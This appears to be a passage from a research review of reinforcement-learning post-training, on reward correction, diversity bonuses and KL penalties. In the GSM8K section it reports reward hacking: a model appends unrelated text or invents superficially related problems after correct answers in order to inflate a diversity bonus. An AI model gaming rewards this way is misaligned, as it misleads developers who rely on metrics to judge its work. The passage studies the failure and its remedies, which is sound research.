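| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.517 |
| Corrected reward | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 |

The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the reward model's score for a glossy image. For their correction, they learned a similar adjustment to the model's internal representation of the prompt, then trained the generator on the adjusted score. The generator ended up with more variety than it started with, even without a diversity bonus.

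This is good evidence that repairing a reward can sometimes prevent narrowing, but the comparison with Flow-GRPO involves a different training method as well as a different reward. The researchers report that the corrected reward also did better than the uncorrected one when both were used with their own method. The benchmark measures variety across prompts that ask for different faces, styles and layouts, so a low score partly reflects failure to follow instructions. Correcting the reward may not help a language model in the same way when one prompt has many equally good answers.

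### What a misplaced diversity bonus can do

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, show how a remedy for repetition can create a new proxy error. For each prompt, their method samples several responses, turns each into an embedding vector, and adds a bonus that grows as the vectors point in more different directions. With two responses, the bonus is proportional to

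$$\log(4 - c^2),$$

where c is the cosine similarity of their vectors. It is log 3 when the vectors are identical and log 4 when they are unrelated.

The bonus works well when the problem is repetition. When asked for a city to visit, a model trained with ordinary GRPO named Tokyo 97 times in 100. With the bonus, the model named 11 cities, and the effective number of answers rose from 1.06 to 3.4. A simpler bonus based on the average distance between pairs of responses gave an effective number of 2.6, with most answers naming one of two cities, because two distant clusters are enough to make the average distance large.

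On GSM8K, the researchers first combined the bonus with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started an unrelated problem about powers of 5. If such text reduced the similarity of two correct responses from 0.95 to 0.3, the bonus would rise by about 0.23 without changing the reward for correctness.

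The researchers then tried to limit the bonus to relevant text by multiplying the bonus by the similarity between the prompt and the response. The model adapted by adding text that was only superficially related. For example, after adding up Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The behaviour stopped when the researchers replaced the correctness reward with a reward model that scored the whole response.

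The bonus made the responses more varied, but the extra variety did not come from different ways of solving the problem. Because the answers were correct, a developer who watched only accuracy and embedding diversity would have thought the bonus was a success. PCMD, with modes defined by solution method, would not have counted the added text. The reward-model version kept some of the benefit, with a 91.2% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts, compared with 87.9% for ordinary GRPO, and about the same single-attempt accuracy.

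*Forty Shades of Blue* tries to prevent this kind of gaming by paying a diversity bonus only to responses above a quality threshold. For each prompt, a reward model scores five responses from the original model, and the threshold is

$$s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average scores. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting. These safeguards should exclude the crudest tricks, but an accepted error with a high score would still earn the bonus, so the method still depends on a sound reward model.

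### Would staying close to the reference model solve both?

A KL penalty limits how far accepted errors can spread and how much the answers can narrow, but including one does not make diagnosis unnecessary, because the policy can still collapse. The slide agent collapsed without a penalty, and nobody has repeated that run with one. Zhao and colleagues did use a penalty, with an initial coefficient of 0.01, and their policy still collapsed as its KL divergence surged. A stronger penalty might have prevented this.

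We also can't predict what training will do from the ideal result of a penalty. Suppose that the original model responded with only the phrase "Thought Process:" once in a million times. On a question that it answered correctly half the time, the phrase and a correct answer would earn the same reward, so the best policy would keep the original ratio between them. Even with a very weak penalty, the phrase would make up only about two in a million responses. It could take over only on questions that the original model almost never answered correctly. In Zhao and colleagues' run it appeared on 94% of questions, so unless the original model could answer hardly any of them, training had ended far from the best policy.

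A stronger penalty can limit accuracy, as it did on ModeBench's algebra problems. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty did no more for quality than stopping early. Chen, Hu and colleagues note that a KL penalty can reduce the loss of variety in image generators, but that its strength must be carefully tuned by trial and error. The evidence therefore supports using a penalty to slow both failures and give developers more time to notice them, but they still have to find the cause.

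A KL penalty preserves faults in the reference model, including any narrowing from earlier fine-tuning. If developers fine-tune a model on data that often mentions goblins and then use it as the reference for reinforcement learning, the penalty will help preserve the model's tendency to mention them. To fix either problem, developers need to change the fine-tuning data or choose an earlier reference model.
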